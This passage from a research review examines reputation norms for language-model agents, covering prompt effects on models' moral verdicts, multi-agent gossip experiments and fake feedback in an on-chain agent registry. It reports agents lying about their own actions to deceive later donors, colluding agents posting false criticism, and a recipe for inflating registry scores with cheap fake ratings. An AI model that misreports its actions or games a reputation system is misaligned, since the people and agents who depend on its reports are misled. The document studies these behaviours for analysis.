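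The relaxation times make time-scale separation more plausible. Pure image scoring needs 34 reassessments, but none of the 21 norms needs more than 17. Phi-3.5 Mini is almost a pure image scorer, but it approves of 3% of refusals to help bad recipients. Even this low rate gives agents another way to regain a good reputation and halves the relaxation time.

### When reputations are private

The ranking reverses when reputations are private. Llama 3.3 70B's norm, which produces the most cooperation when reputations are public, now produces almost none. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring and so mostly ignores the recipient's reputation, still produces a moderate amount. Pires and colleagues conclude that the move towards simple standing improves cooperation when reputations are public and harms it when they are private.

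The equations for private assessment treat different agents' opinions as independent, even though every agent in the model sees every donation and consults the same language model. Agents that ask the same model about the same donation would often get the same answer, including the same mistakes. If every agent sees every donation and assessment errors are rare, simple standing can resist unconditional cooperators at b/c = 5 once agents share more than 75% of their errors. The collapse predicted for norms near simple standing is therefore closer to a worst case. Shared errors do not protect stern judging in the same way.

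### Steering the verdicts

Pires and colleagues also repeated the test on four models, adding one of four instructions to the prompts. In "motivation", they told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. In "signalling", they asked whether the opinion clearly rewarded cooperative behaviour and discouraged the opposite. In "empathising", they asked what the model would have done in the donor's place, and in "universalisation", they asked what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged the same way. Each cell gives the approval rate for helping a bad recipient, then for refusing to help one.

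| Model | No instruction | Motivation | Signalling | Empathising | Universalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% / 70% | 87% / 44% | 64% / 30% | 61% / 68% | 47% / 43% |
| Phi-4 | 100% / 53% | 100% / 48% | 100% / 37% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% / 1% | 83% / 0% | 32% / 0% | 31% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% / 21% | 100% / 15% | 100% / 15% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 15% |

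Motivation moved all four models towards image scoring, though Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B only slightly. Signalling made all four approve less often of refusing to help a bad recipient. But it also halved Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping a bad recipient, so that model did not end up closer to image scoring. Universalisation made Llama 3.1 8B disapprove of nearly all donors, including 98% of those who helped good recipients.

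Asking a model for more cooperation can make discriminators less stable. Without instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's norm keeps discriminators stable at any b/c above 1.06 when reputations are public. With the motivation prompt, the stable range ends at about 2.4, so unconditional cooperators could invade at b/c = 5. For Phi-4, only the empathising instruction, which doesn't mention cooperation, brings b/c = 5 into the stable range. A developer would need to know whether reputations will be public before choosing an instruction, and then test it on the model in question.

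### Newer models

The 21 models date from 2023 to early 2025. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* reports the most recent comparable test, which was run on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between September and December 2025. The models judged one player's choice in a three-player public goods game, given all three players' reputations. The prompt labelled the actions X and Y to avoid loaded words, and each question was asked 50 times.

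Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, regardless of reputation, which is close to image scoring. That doesn't fit a steady shift towards simple standing. But the two tests are hard to compare, because withholding from a group with one bad member also hurts the good one. An observer therefore has a reason to disapprove that doesn't exist with a single recipient.

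Background information had the opposite effect to the motivation prompt. One version summarised the common features of the leading eight. Another gave the goal of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders, and added that withholding from players with a bad reputation can be acceptable. With either version, both models approved more often of withholding from two bad players and less often of helping them. They still rarely approved when a good player withheld because only one of the others was bad, although the most successful norms in that game require approval in this case. Telling a model that refusing can be justified seems to matter more than giving it cooperation as a goal, though no study has compared the two instructions on the same model.

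No one appears to have tested models released in 2026 on this task. Norms differ so much between versions of one model family that predicting the new models' norms from earlier versions would be little better than guessing.

### From judging people to acting as an agent

All the donors and recipients in the stories were people, and refusing a hungry person may look worse than refusing a piece of software. An easy test would be to replace the names with those of AI agents and rerun the prompts.

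The evolutionary model also gives every agent the same norm, whereas real agents will run on different language models. Suppose one observer uses Claude 3.5 Haiku and another uses Llama 3.3 70B, and both consider a recipient bad. If their answers to individual stories are otherwise unrelated, the published probabilities imply that they will disagree about the donor more than 70% of the time, whether the donor helps or refuses. These disagreements don't require any errors, and a shared transaction log wouldn't prevent them.

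A bigger problem is that a model may judge an action wrong for someone else and still take it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this with 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral rule brings some advantage. Each model first judged which option was right for a character described in the third person, and in a separate call chose as that character. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct took the action it had judged wrong in one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. Llama 3.1 8B also showed a gap between judgment and action, but the test detected none in Qwen 2.5 7B. Pires and colleagues included both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B among the 21 models they tested, so a stated norm may be a better guide to conduct for Qwen than for Llama. The test also detected no gap in Tulu 3, which starts from the same base weights as Llama 3.1 8B but had different later training. Reasoning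 about the stakes before acting narrowed the gap in both OLMo and Llama.

Other papers differ on how closely models' behaviour follows their judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between judgement and behaviour widens sharply once models act as autonomous agents. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) finds that models' own decisions match what they call morally right, rather than what they expect people to do. The second finding is weaker evidence about deployed agents, because choosing in a written dilemma differs from spending a user's money.

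Agents may also follow a fixed habit whatever they know. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five production models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a game where six players pay into a pool to avert a possible loss. Several models correctly said which choice paid more at a given risk, yet their contributions hardly changed with the risk. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk and so nothing to gain. The game has no reputations, but an agent with a similar habit in the donation game would be an unconditional cooperator, helping recipients whatever its opinion of them.

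Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that tests of single models cannot predict a group's norms. They count a regularity as a norm only if agents maintain it by affecting something the others act as if they care about, and if similar groups could have settled on a different regularity. Their test is to take away the agents' means of affecting one another and see whether the regularity disappears. For reputation, that means running the same agents with and without access to each other's records. If they help equally often and help the same recipients either way, their judgments of one another aren't sustaining cooperation. This test needs agents that play the game themselves, like those in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*.

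## How language-model agents cooperate when reputations are available

### Strategies in one sentence

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 language-model agents play a variant of the donation game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. The donor could give away any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles, never met the same partner twice and did not know when the game would end.

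A donor saw what share the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what share its partner in that encounter had given the turn before, and so on for up to three steps. This was just enough information to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before the first round and was meant to follow it for the whole game. Each generation played the game twice, with resources and records reset between games. The six agents with the highest average final resources moved on to the next generation, and six new agents that had read their strategies joined them. Each run lasted ten generations and used a single model.

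Cooperation increased greatly in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five GPT-4o runs, and rose and then collapsed in several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs. First-generation donations averaged 50% to 54% in the three successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold for initial donations, which would fit the tipping points in the theory, but five runs are too few to establish one.

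When donors saw only the recipient's own last donation, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer chain may allow more complex norms, or may simply show donors how generous the population is.

One of the published strategies, from a Claude agent in the tenth generation, fits the second explanation better. It starts by donating 62%. After that, it normally gives 19 percentage points more than a weighted average of the donations in the chain, capped at 89%. The recipient's own donation counts for 76% of the average, its partner's for 19% and the one before that for 5%. But a recipient that gave less than 24% gets between 25% and 47%.

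If everyone used this strategy, donations would reach the cap by the third round. A defector would get only 25%, so the strategy punishes free riders. But giving a defector 25% makes the punisher look stingy, which is the scoring dilemma again. Ignoring a few small adjustments, the next donor would give the punisher about 42%, compared with 89% if it had given the defector 89%. The defector's record also counts against the punisher because it lowers the weighted average, whereas under a norm with justified refusal, that record would excuse the low donation. The strategy comes from one randomly chosen agent, so other agents may have judged differently.

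### Taking gossip away

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* includes a comparison close to the one Anagnou and Salge ask for, since the same agents play with and without a way to affect one another's reputations. In its system, ALIGN, one module of each agent chooses actions and another writes public messages. Nine agents play 36 rounds of a donation game, each with one donor and one recipient. Donating costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 5. Only these two see what the donor does. The recipient then posts a message about the donor that all agents can read, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Agents reconsider what to do before every action, so their strategies can change at any time.

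The prompts told agents to maximise their own long-term payoff. Some prompts described the game as indefinite and others as 36 rounds long, but every game stopped after 36 rounds. The table shows the share of encounters in which donors helped, averaged over five runs. The last two columns cover games described as indefinite in which recipients could post only a 0 or a 1.

| Model | No gossip, endless | Gossip, endless | Gossip, known end | 0 or 1, meaning not agreed | 0 or 1, meaning agreed |
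|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 26% | 47% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 10% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 20% | 99% |

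Six of the eight models never helped without gossip, but all eight helped in most encounters with it, so those six clearly depend on gossip to cooperate. Results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. Gemini's figures are close to what three fully cooperative runs and two runs with no cooperation would produce.

GPT-4o mini's results are harder to interpret. It helped 96% of the time even when it was told that the game would end. In a second game, where paired agents decide simultaneously whether to help each other, it cooperated 91% of the time without gossip and 95% with it. Much of its cooperation therefore seems to depend little on reputation.

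*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* concludes that binary signals cannot fully replace gossip, but the evidence for this is weak when agents agree on what the signals mean. With that agreement, DeepSeek (in both modes), GPT-4o mini and o4-mini did at least as well with binary signals as with full messages. The other four did worse, but the differences are modest compared with the variation between runs. Agreement on the meaning mattered much more than the choice between signals and messages, especially for o4-mini, whose cooperation fell to 20% without it. This gives some support for modelling such agents with the theory's good-or-bad reputations, provided that they share a convention.

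In the main runs, the prompt also gave agents a hint about how to check whether departing from a strategy would benefit them. Without the hint, Gemini's cooperation rose from 60% to 91% while LLaMA's fell from 94% to 58%, so the ranking of the weaker models depends on the prompt.

Gossip had similar effects in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where buyers posted reviews. Sellers running on DeepSeek in reasoning mode offered high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them. For GPT-4o mini, the share rose only from 0% to 13%.

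### When helping is worth the cost

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also derives when self-interested agents can sustain cooperation. It uses a discount factor γ, which means that a payoff one round later is worth γ times as much as the same payoff now. Agents alternate between donor and recipient. If an agent helps now and the next donor rewards it, the agent pays c and gets a benefit worth γb. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γb is at least c, or

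γ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold is 0.2, and the main experiments set γ to 0.99. The condition matters only if future donors can learn what the agent did. Without a public signal, refusing saves c and has no consequences, because the recipient never meets the donor again. A known final round also rules out cooperation. The last donor gains nothing by helping, so its choice can't reward earlier behaviour. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first.

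Even above the threshold, cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. If all donors refuse whatever the messages say, no agent gains by helping.

The published proof for gossip has a gap because it does not address the discriminator's dilemma. In the proof, donors help anyone who has never been reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal truthfully. A donor that refuses a known defector is therefore reported too, and loses all future help. It would do better to help the defector, so the proposed strategy is not an equilibrium once someone has defected.

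Simple standing closes the gap at the same threshold. Under this norm, a donor that refuses a good recipient saves c but loses γb when it is next a recipient, while a donor that refuses a bad recipient saves c and loses nothing. Each donor therefore does best to help the good and refuse the bad, whatever has happened before. Recipients have no reason to lie, since the donor's reputation doesn't affect their own payoff. The result holds, but agents have to consider the recipient's reputation when they read a report of a refusal.

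Some models responded to the discount factor much as the theory predicts. At γ = 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek in reasoning mode never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek helped 80% of the time and o4-mini 97%. GPT-4o mini helped in every encounter at both values, so it again seems to help by default.

### Defectors and false gossip

In one test, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* added an agent that always refused to help and never posted messages. The other agents helped it less and less as they gained experience with it and read one another's criticism of it. In another test, two attackers always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers.

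Both tests show that agents can identify persistent free riders, but not whether agents excuse others for refusing to help free riders. The silent defector posts nothing, so a refusal to help it doesn't appear on the donor's public record. The colluders criticise regular agents however those agents behave, so refusing a colluder adds little to the criticism a regular agent already receives. A harder test would include a defector that truthfully reports every time a donor refuses it.

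Letting donors report their own actions had mixed effects. DeepSeek in reasoning mode still always helped and always told the truth, and o4-mini helped 94% of the time and reported truthfully 97% of the time. Qwen never helped, and told the truth in only 36% of its reports. LLaMA helped 15% of the time and was honest 15% of the time, as one would expect from an agent that always claims to have helped. Public messages from recipients did not stop these models from trying to deceive future donors, even though deception earned them less in the long run.

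### Choosing partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents can choose whom they deal with, whereas agents in ALIGN have to deal with whomever they meet. RepuNet has 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some begin with a preference for the common good and others for their own gain. After each encounter, an agent updates its private opinion of its partner, which consists of a short description and a score from −1 to 1. It may pass this opinion on as gossip, and it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. Agents that hear the gossip can also revise their opinions and cut ties.

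Ren and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, an investment game, and an energy-saving programme that agents could join or ignore. Each experiment continued until cooperation stabilised. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
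| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations made a large difference, but gossip made hardly any. This suggests that agents relied mostly on their own experience of a partner, which is closer to direct than to indirect reciprocity. Cooperative agents also formed dense clusters and isolated agents with low scores, which violates the theory's assumption that every agent is equally likely to meet a good recipient.

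Partner choice may also explain how agents could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma at all. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the terms Clark and colleagues use, the gain from defecting against a cooperator is 1 and the loss from cooperating with a defector is 0.5. For cooperation to be stable when agents judge only by past actions, their condition would require the gain to be below one third. But that condition is for agents that cannot leave a bad partner, whereas Ren and colleagues' agents can.

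About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive. If agents rarely pass on bad news, strangers will learn about free riders slowly, which may be another reason removing gossip did so little harm.

### Agents that learn from payoffs

Language-model agents start with whatever they learned about reputation in training, whereas agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning must learn its value from their payoffs while reputations and strategies change together. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports preliminary results for 500 Q-learners, agents that estimate what each action earns in each situation and usually take the one with the highest estimate. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each agent sees both players' public reputations. A central system assigns these reputations by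 a fixed norm.

The agents learned to discriminate and to cooperate with one another under stern judging and simple standing, but ended up defecting under image scoring and shunning. Defection is the expected result for image scoring, given the discriminator's dilemma.

Cooperation also depended on whether enough agents became discriminators. Discriminators and defectors competed at first, but once there were enough discriminators, the rest of the population quickly followed. Stern judging required fewer discriminators than simple standing. Agents were more likely to reach this tipping point if their learning was somewhat random, or if the size of each update depended on how often they had met the situation. The effect of update size makes sense because agents in a mostly defecting population seldom see the benefit of a good reputation, and would otherwise learn about it slowly.

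Earlier researchers, including Smit and Santos in a 2024 paper, were more pessimistic about reputation among learning agents. Chiva Gil attributes the difference to the learning algorithm and to what agents can observe. So a developer can't infer from the norm alone that learning agents will cooperate.

The learning curves cover about 800 episodes and show cooperation but not reputations, so they don't show directly which of the two settles first. Among discriminators with public reputations, both successful norms have a relaxation time of about one reassessment when errors are rare. Reputations probably kept up with learning at that stage, but the shift at the tipping point was fast, so any lag would most likely be there.

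### One artificial agent among many people

In mixed populations, an artificial agent could help people sustain cooperation among themselves. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) explores this possibility in a mathematical model where 100 adaptive agents stand in for people. They hold private opinions of one another and copy strategies that earn more. A fixed share of their interactions is with an artificial agent that never changes its strategy. The adaptive agents judge it by its actions alone, because experiments suggest that people pay less attention to the intentions of machines than to those of humans.

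Without an artificial discriminator, cooperation was close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, and stayed below 65% under image scoring. Adding one raised cooperation under all four norms. Under simple standing, a small share of interactions with the discriminator was enough. Stern judging and shunning required a larger share, at which point cooperation jumped to nearly 100%.

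The artificial agent can do this because it can reliably tell helpers from defectors. In the published equations, it always regards itself as good, so, barring errors, it judges anyone who helps it as good and anyone who refuses as bad. Disagreements about third parties can't affect these judgments. It then rewards the helpers, so defecting no longer gives the highest payoff. By contrast, an artificial agent that helped everyone reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing.

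Most of the population ended up cooperating unconditionally and left the artificial agent to refuse to cooperate with defectors, which Pires and Santos describe as delegation. This also makes the population dependent on the artificial agent, since defectors could exploit the unconditional cooperators if that agent disappeared.

More cooperation didn't always bring more agreement about reputations. Disagreement fell under simple standing but rose under shunning, where almost everyone had previously agreed that everyone was bad. If people applied stern judging to the artificial agent as well as to one another, cooperation could still rise sharply while their opinions of one another remained no better than chance.

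The model assumes that all copies of the artificial agent share one opinion of each person, including any mistakes. It also assumes time-scale separation, so it can't show how long people would need to interact with the artificial agent before it made a difference.

### Four donations per agent

In the other studies, whether reputations had time to settle depends mainly on how often each agent acted and when it could change its behaviour.

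| Study | Agents | Length | When behaviour can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | 12 | 2 games per generation, 6 turns as donor in each | between generations |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | 9 | 4 turns as donor | before every action |
| Ren and colleagues | 20 | until cooperation stabilised | before every action |
| Chiva Gil | 500 | about 800 learning episodes | throughout |
| Pires and Santos | 100 and one artificial agent | reputations assumed settled | after reputations settle |

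Each agent in ALIGN acts as donor four times. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and each pair meets once in the 36 rounds, so each agent has eight encounters and is the donor in half of them. The reported image scores, which range from −4 to 4, confirm this.

Four reassessments are enough for reputations to settle under some norms but far too few under others. If a population of discriminators starts with good reputations and both error rates are 1%, agents would help in about 98% of encounters over the first four reassessments under public simple standing and about 95% under image scoring. In the long run, the figures would be 97% and 33%. Five of the models achieved cooperation rates of 94% to 100% with gossip, which is compatible with either long-run outcome. Their reputations had time to settle if the agents judge by simple standing, but if they judge by image scoring, the experiment ended before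 the decline could show.

The lower rates of Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are unlikely to be an early stage of that decline, because the decline would have taken much longer to reach 60% or 70%. Those agents must have been refusing for other reasons.

Vallinder and Hughes come closer to separating the two time scales, since each agent's written strategy stays the same throughout a game. But their agents act as donor only six times per game. Each generation's second game starts without records from the first, so every game begins with a round in which donors know nothing about recipients. Selection therefore acts partly on how generous agents are in that round. Ren and colleagues' stopping rule is better suited to finding an equilibrium, although a slow decline can look stable over a few rounds.

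A longer version of ALIGN would need many more agents. Under image scoring with 1% errors, three relaxation times are about 100 turns as donor. If no pair may meet twice, each agent needs 200 different partners, counting its turns as recipient, so the population must have at least 201 members. An easier first step would be to start some runs with messages that criticise everyone. All the published runs began with an empty message log, and none tested whether agents can recover from bad reputations.

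### Which norm the agents follow

None of the three experiments with language-model agents identifies the norm its agents used. Chiva Gil, and Pires and Santos, know the norm only because they imposed it.

The "image score" in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* is the number of times an agent helped minus the number of times it refused, so a high score is not evidence of image scoring. With four decisions per agent, an average cooperation rate of 94% gives a score of about 3.5 regardless of what the agents thought of one another, and a population of unconditional cooperators would score 4.

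The gossip is more informative, but it isn't enough to show which of the five norms the agents follow. Agents usually praised donors who helped. When donors refused, the reasoning models mostly criticised them and the chat models mostly stayed neutral. But the norms differ only in how they judge donors who met a recipient with a bad reputation, and the published figures group the gossip's tone by what the donor did, not by the recipient's reputation.

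Agents in highly cooperative populations rarely have to judge whether a refusal was justified. DeepSeek in reasoning mode made 180 donations in its five main runs without one refusal, so its agents never had to do so. The test with a silent defector did produce refusals, but no message reported them.

An experimenter could identify the norm by giving a few agents bad reputations, then making some donors refuse those agents and others refuse agents with good reputations. If later donors help both groups of refusers equally often, they are judging by the action alone. If they more often help the donors who refused bad recipients, they accept a bad reputation as a reason to refuse. The recipients' messages should be worded identically in both cases, so that the tone of the report doesn't affect how later donors judge the refusal.

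The way agents retrieve messages could determine how they judge each other. In ALIGN, each agent reads the complete message log, which would become too long in a large population. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* suggests retrieving only the messages about the current partner. An agent would then learn that its partner had refused someone, but not the reputation of the agent refused, unless the report included it. Without that information, agents that could have judged by simple standing would have little choice but to judge by the action alone.

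## Reputation records of deployed AI agents

Since January 2026, deployed AI agents have been able to build public reputations through ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without an existing reason for trust. Other blockchains now have the same registries, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports a total of more than 550,000 registered agents by October 2026.

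Most of what follows comes from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers every registration and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026.

### What a feedback record holds

Each registered agent has a numbered token with an owner. The token can link to a registration file that describes the agent's services. A separate registry stores feedback records, each of which identifies the agent and gives a score and the reviewer's address, which works like an account number. A record can also include two free-text tags for what the score measures, such as "uptime" or "quality", and a link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. Any address may rate an agent except those of its owner and operators, but anyone can create as many addresses as they like.

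These records mostly leave out the recipient's reputation, which simple standing and stern judging require. In ERC-8004 the recipient is the client, and a reader can look up the client's reputation only if the client's address belongs to a registered agent. The first draft by De Rossi and colleagues required clients to register, and required the rated agent to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the task. The deployed version has neither requirement, so its records mostly support judging by the action alone, as image scoring does.

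Clients usually pay for what they get, so the scores are closer to seller ratings than to judgments of donors in a donation game. But once a client has paid, a provider can save the cost of doing good work, much as a donor saves c by refusing to give.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
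| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Records with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

About a fifth of the 173,473 registered agents have any feedback. The share is 56% on Base but only 5% on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. Many registrations are placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base have a valid registration file that lists at least one service. Even among rated agents on Base, 41% have no link to a registration file, so a client could not have found their services through the registry.

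In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) examined the first 10,000 agents. Of these, 628 had feedback, totalling 980 records. A single automated client wrote 645 of the records, nearly all tagged "liveness" or "trust". Much of this early reputation seems to show whether an agent responds to a monitoring program, which is weak evidence of how it treats clients.

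### Why a public ledger is not public assessment

Everyone can read the same records in the registry, which offers a function that averages scores. Whoever calls the function must list the reviewers to include and may also select tags. The registry itself does not assign an agent a reputation. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, points out that marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each compute their own version of an agent's reputation.

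Suppose reviewers A, B and C give an agent scores of 100, 90 and 20. A reader that trusts only A and B calculates an average of 95, while one that trusts only B and C gets 55. If both readers deal only with agents that score at least 60, they disagree about this agent although neither has made an error. Their assessments are private even though every record is public, because each assessment depends on which reviewers the reader trusts.

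Assessment is more private when readers' lists overlap less. Readers with similar lists have correlated opinions, like agents that judge the same donations for themselves. Readers with entirely different lists are closer to agents that watch separate donations, and no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable under those conditions. If all readers took their scores from one provider, the result would be close to public assessment. Xiong and colleagues mention one such provider, Helixa, which ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, but only Helixa's users share that score.

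A score can be ambiguous even when it has a tag. On Ethereum, some scores tagged "review" appear to be out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, the score in 730 records is a revenue figure. A reader that averages ratings of 4 out of 5 and 86 out of 100 without rescaling them gets 45, although both reviewers were satisfied.

Agents registered on two networks offer a test of whether their scores reflect one underlying reputation. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two networks were uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.05). For the 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base, the rank correlation was 0.14, which is not statistically significant in such a small group.

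### False feedback

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's address got its first funds and flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same source. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, since customers of one exchange could also receive their first funds from the same address. But the largest groups behave like automated campaigns. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then stopped reviewing. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote almost 22,000 records about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all the feedback on that network.

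Evidence attached to a record doesn't help much, because nobody has to verify it. On Base, 92.6% of the records with a claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records with no evidence. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the type that agents there use, and those payments didn't necessarily go to the agents they reviewed.

Removing all feedback from flagged reviewers leaves 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base with no feedback. Among the agents that still have some, the typical score falls by 11 points on Ethereum but rises by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so coordinated feedback doesn't always raise scores.

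False records also weaken the incentive to behave well. Under public simple standing with 1% errors, helping a good recipient is in an agent's interest once b/c exceeds 1.03. If a share φ of records is unrelated to agents' conduct and readers count them anyway, helping raises the chance of a good reputation by only 1 − φ times as much, and the threshold becomes 1.03/(1 − φ). Flagged reviewers wrote 41% of the records on Ethereum, 96% on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base. If all those records were unrelated to conduct and readers still counted them, the thresholds would be about 1.8, 28 and 14, respectively.

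Manipulating a score is cheap. The median fee for a feedback record is 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.3 cents on Base. The registry accepts scores of up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so a single record can move an average anywhere. The most-rated agent has 1,552 records and an average of 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would bring that down to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 blocks this attack but leaves a slower one. To raise the average of n scores from m to a target τ, an attacker needs

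n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

new scores of 100, rounded up. Because most agents have few records, the median agent needs only one to reach 90.

A reader can protect itself by counting only reviewers it trusts, but that makes opinions more private. Zhang and colleagues accept this and propose a system without a common score. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough free capacity connects payer and provider. If honest agents extend a total of 20 units to a group of fraudsters, they can have at most 20 at risk with that group at any time, however many fake identities it creates and however much those identities trust one another. This limits losses from false feedback, but without a common score, two clients can reach opposite conclusions about the same provider, so the theory's results for public reputations would not apply.

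### Averages and overwriting

In the reputation equations, a new verdict replaces the old one. In a running average, the nth record has a weight of only 1/n:

new average = old average + (new score − old average) / n.

If an agent earns 100 perfect scores and then fails its next 100 clients, its average is still 50 out of 100. If each new score instead overwrites the last, a single failure gives it a bad reputation. Averaging makes sense when conduct is steady and single verdicts are noisy, but it reacts slowly when conduct changes.

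Averaging records instead of overwriting them also slows the convergence of a population's reputations. Suppose donors help with a probability equal to the recipient's average, and all agents collect records at the same pace. If the relaxation rate under overwriting is r, the nth record under averaging closes a fraction r/n of the remaining distance to equilibrium. The distance then shrinks roughly as n^(−r), far more slowly than exponential decay. For discriminators under image scoring with 1% errors, r is 0.03. After 100 records per agent, 5% of the initial distance would remain under overwriting and about 88% under averaging. Under averaging, reducing the distance to 37% of its initial value would take hundreds of trillions of records per agent.

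A compromise is to give each new record a fixed weight, so that older ones fade. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) updates reputations this way in its model of agent markets. With a weight of 10%, convergence is slow but finite in practice. It takes ten times as long as under overwriting, or about 340 records per relaxation time for image scoring among discriminators.

### Have these reputations had time to settle?

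One can apply the relaxation rates to the registry by treating each record as one reassessment. The table shows how much of the initial distance to equilibrium would remain after the average number of records per rated agent, counting an agent's initial reputation as one record. A rate of 1 corresponds to public simple standing, and 0.03 is image scoring's slowest rate at 1% errors.

| Effect of a new record | Relaxation rate | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
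|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the old reputation | 1 | 14% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Replaces the old reputation | 0.03 | 94% | 82% | 88% |
| Joins a running average | 1 | 33% | 13% | 19% |
| Joins a running average | 0.03 | 98% | 95% | 96% |

If new assessments overwrote old ones under a norm that converges quickly, reputations on BNB Smart Chain and Base would have had time to settle, and those on Ethereum would be close to settling. Under image scoring, reputations on all three networks would still mostly reflect their initial values.

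Even these figures make the records look more complete than they are, because they leave out the four fifths of registered agents that have no feedback. Records are also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. Without the 20 linked reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, the average there falls from 6.8 records to about 1.8, and the 0.1% in the first row becomes 17%. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Extra records for an agent whose reputation has already settled don't help other agents' reputations settle, so the average distance that remains is always larger than the average number of records suggests.

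Removing all flagged feedback leaves about 1.2 records per rated agent on Ethereum and 0.3 on each of the other two networks. Most rated agents on those two would then never have been reassessed, and no norm converges fast enough to make up for that. The calculation also assumes that each record is a judgment of how an agent treated a client, but many are automated checks or reports of some other quantity.

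A later count shows more feedback but a similar imbalance. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 527,270 records for 386,665 registered agents on 26 networks in August 2026. They used a different method from Xiong and colleagues, so the higher count isn't evidence of growth. Base had 79% of the records, or 10.3 per registered agent, compared with 0.11 on Ethereum and 0.05 on BNB Smart Chain. Even if each agent were reassessed 10.3 times, image scoring at its slowest would leave 74% of the initial distance.

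### How often agents change

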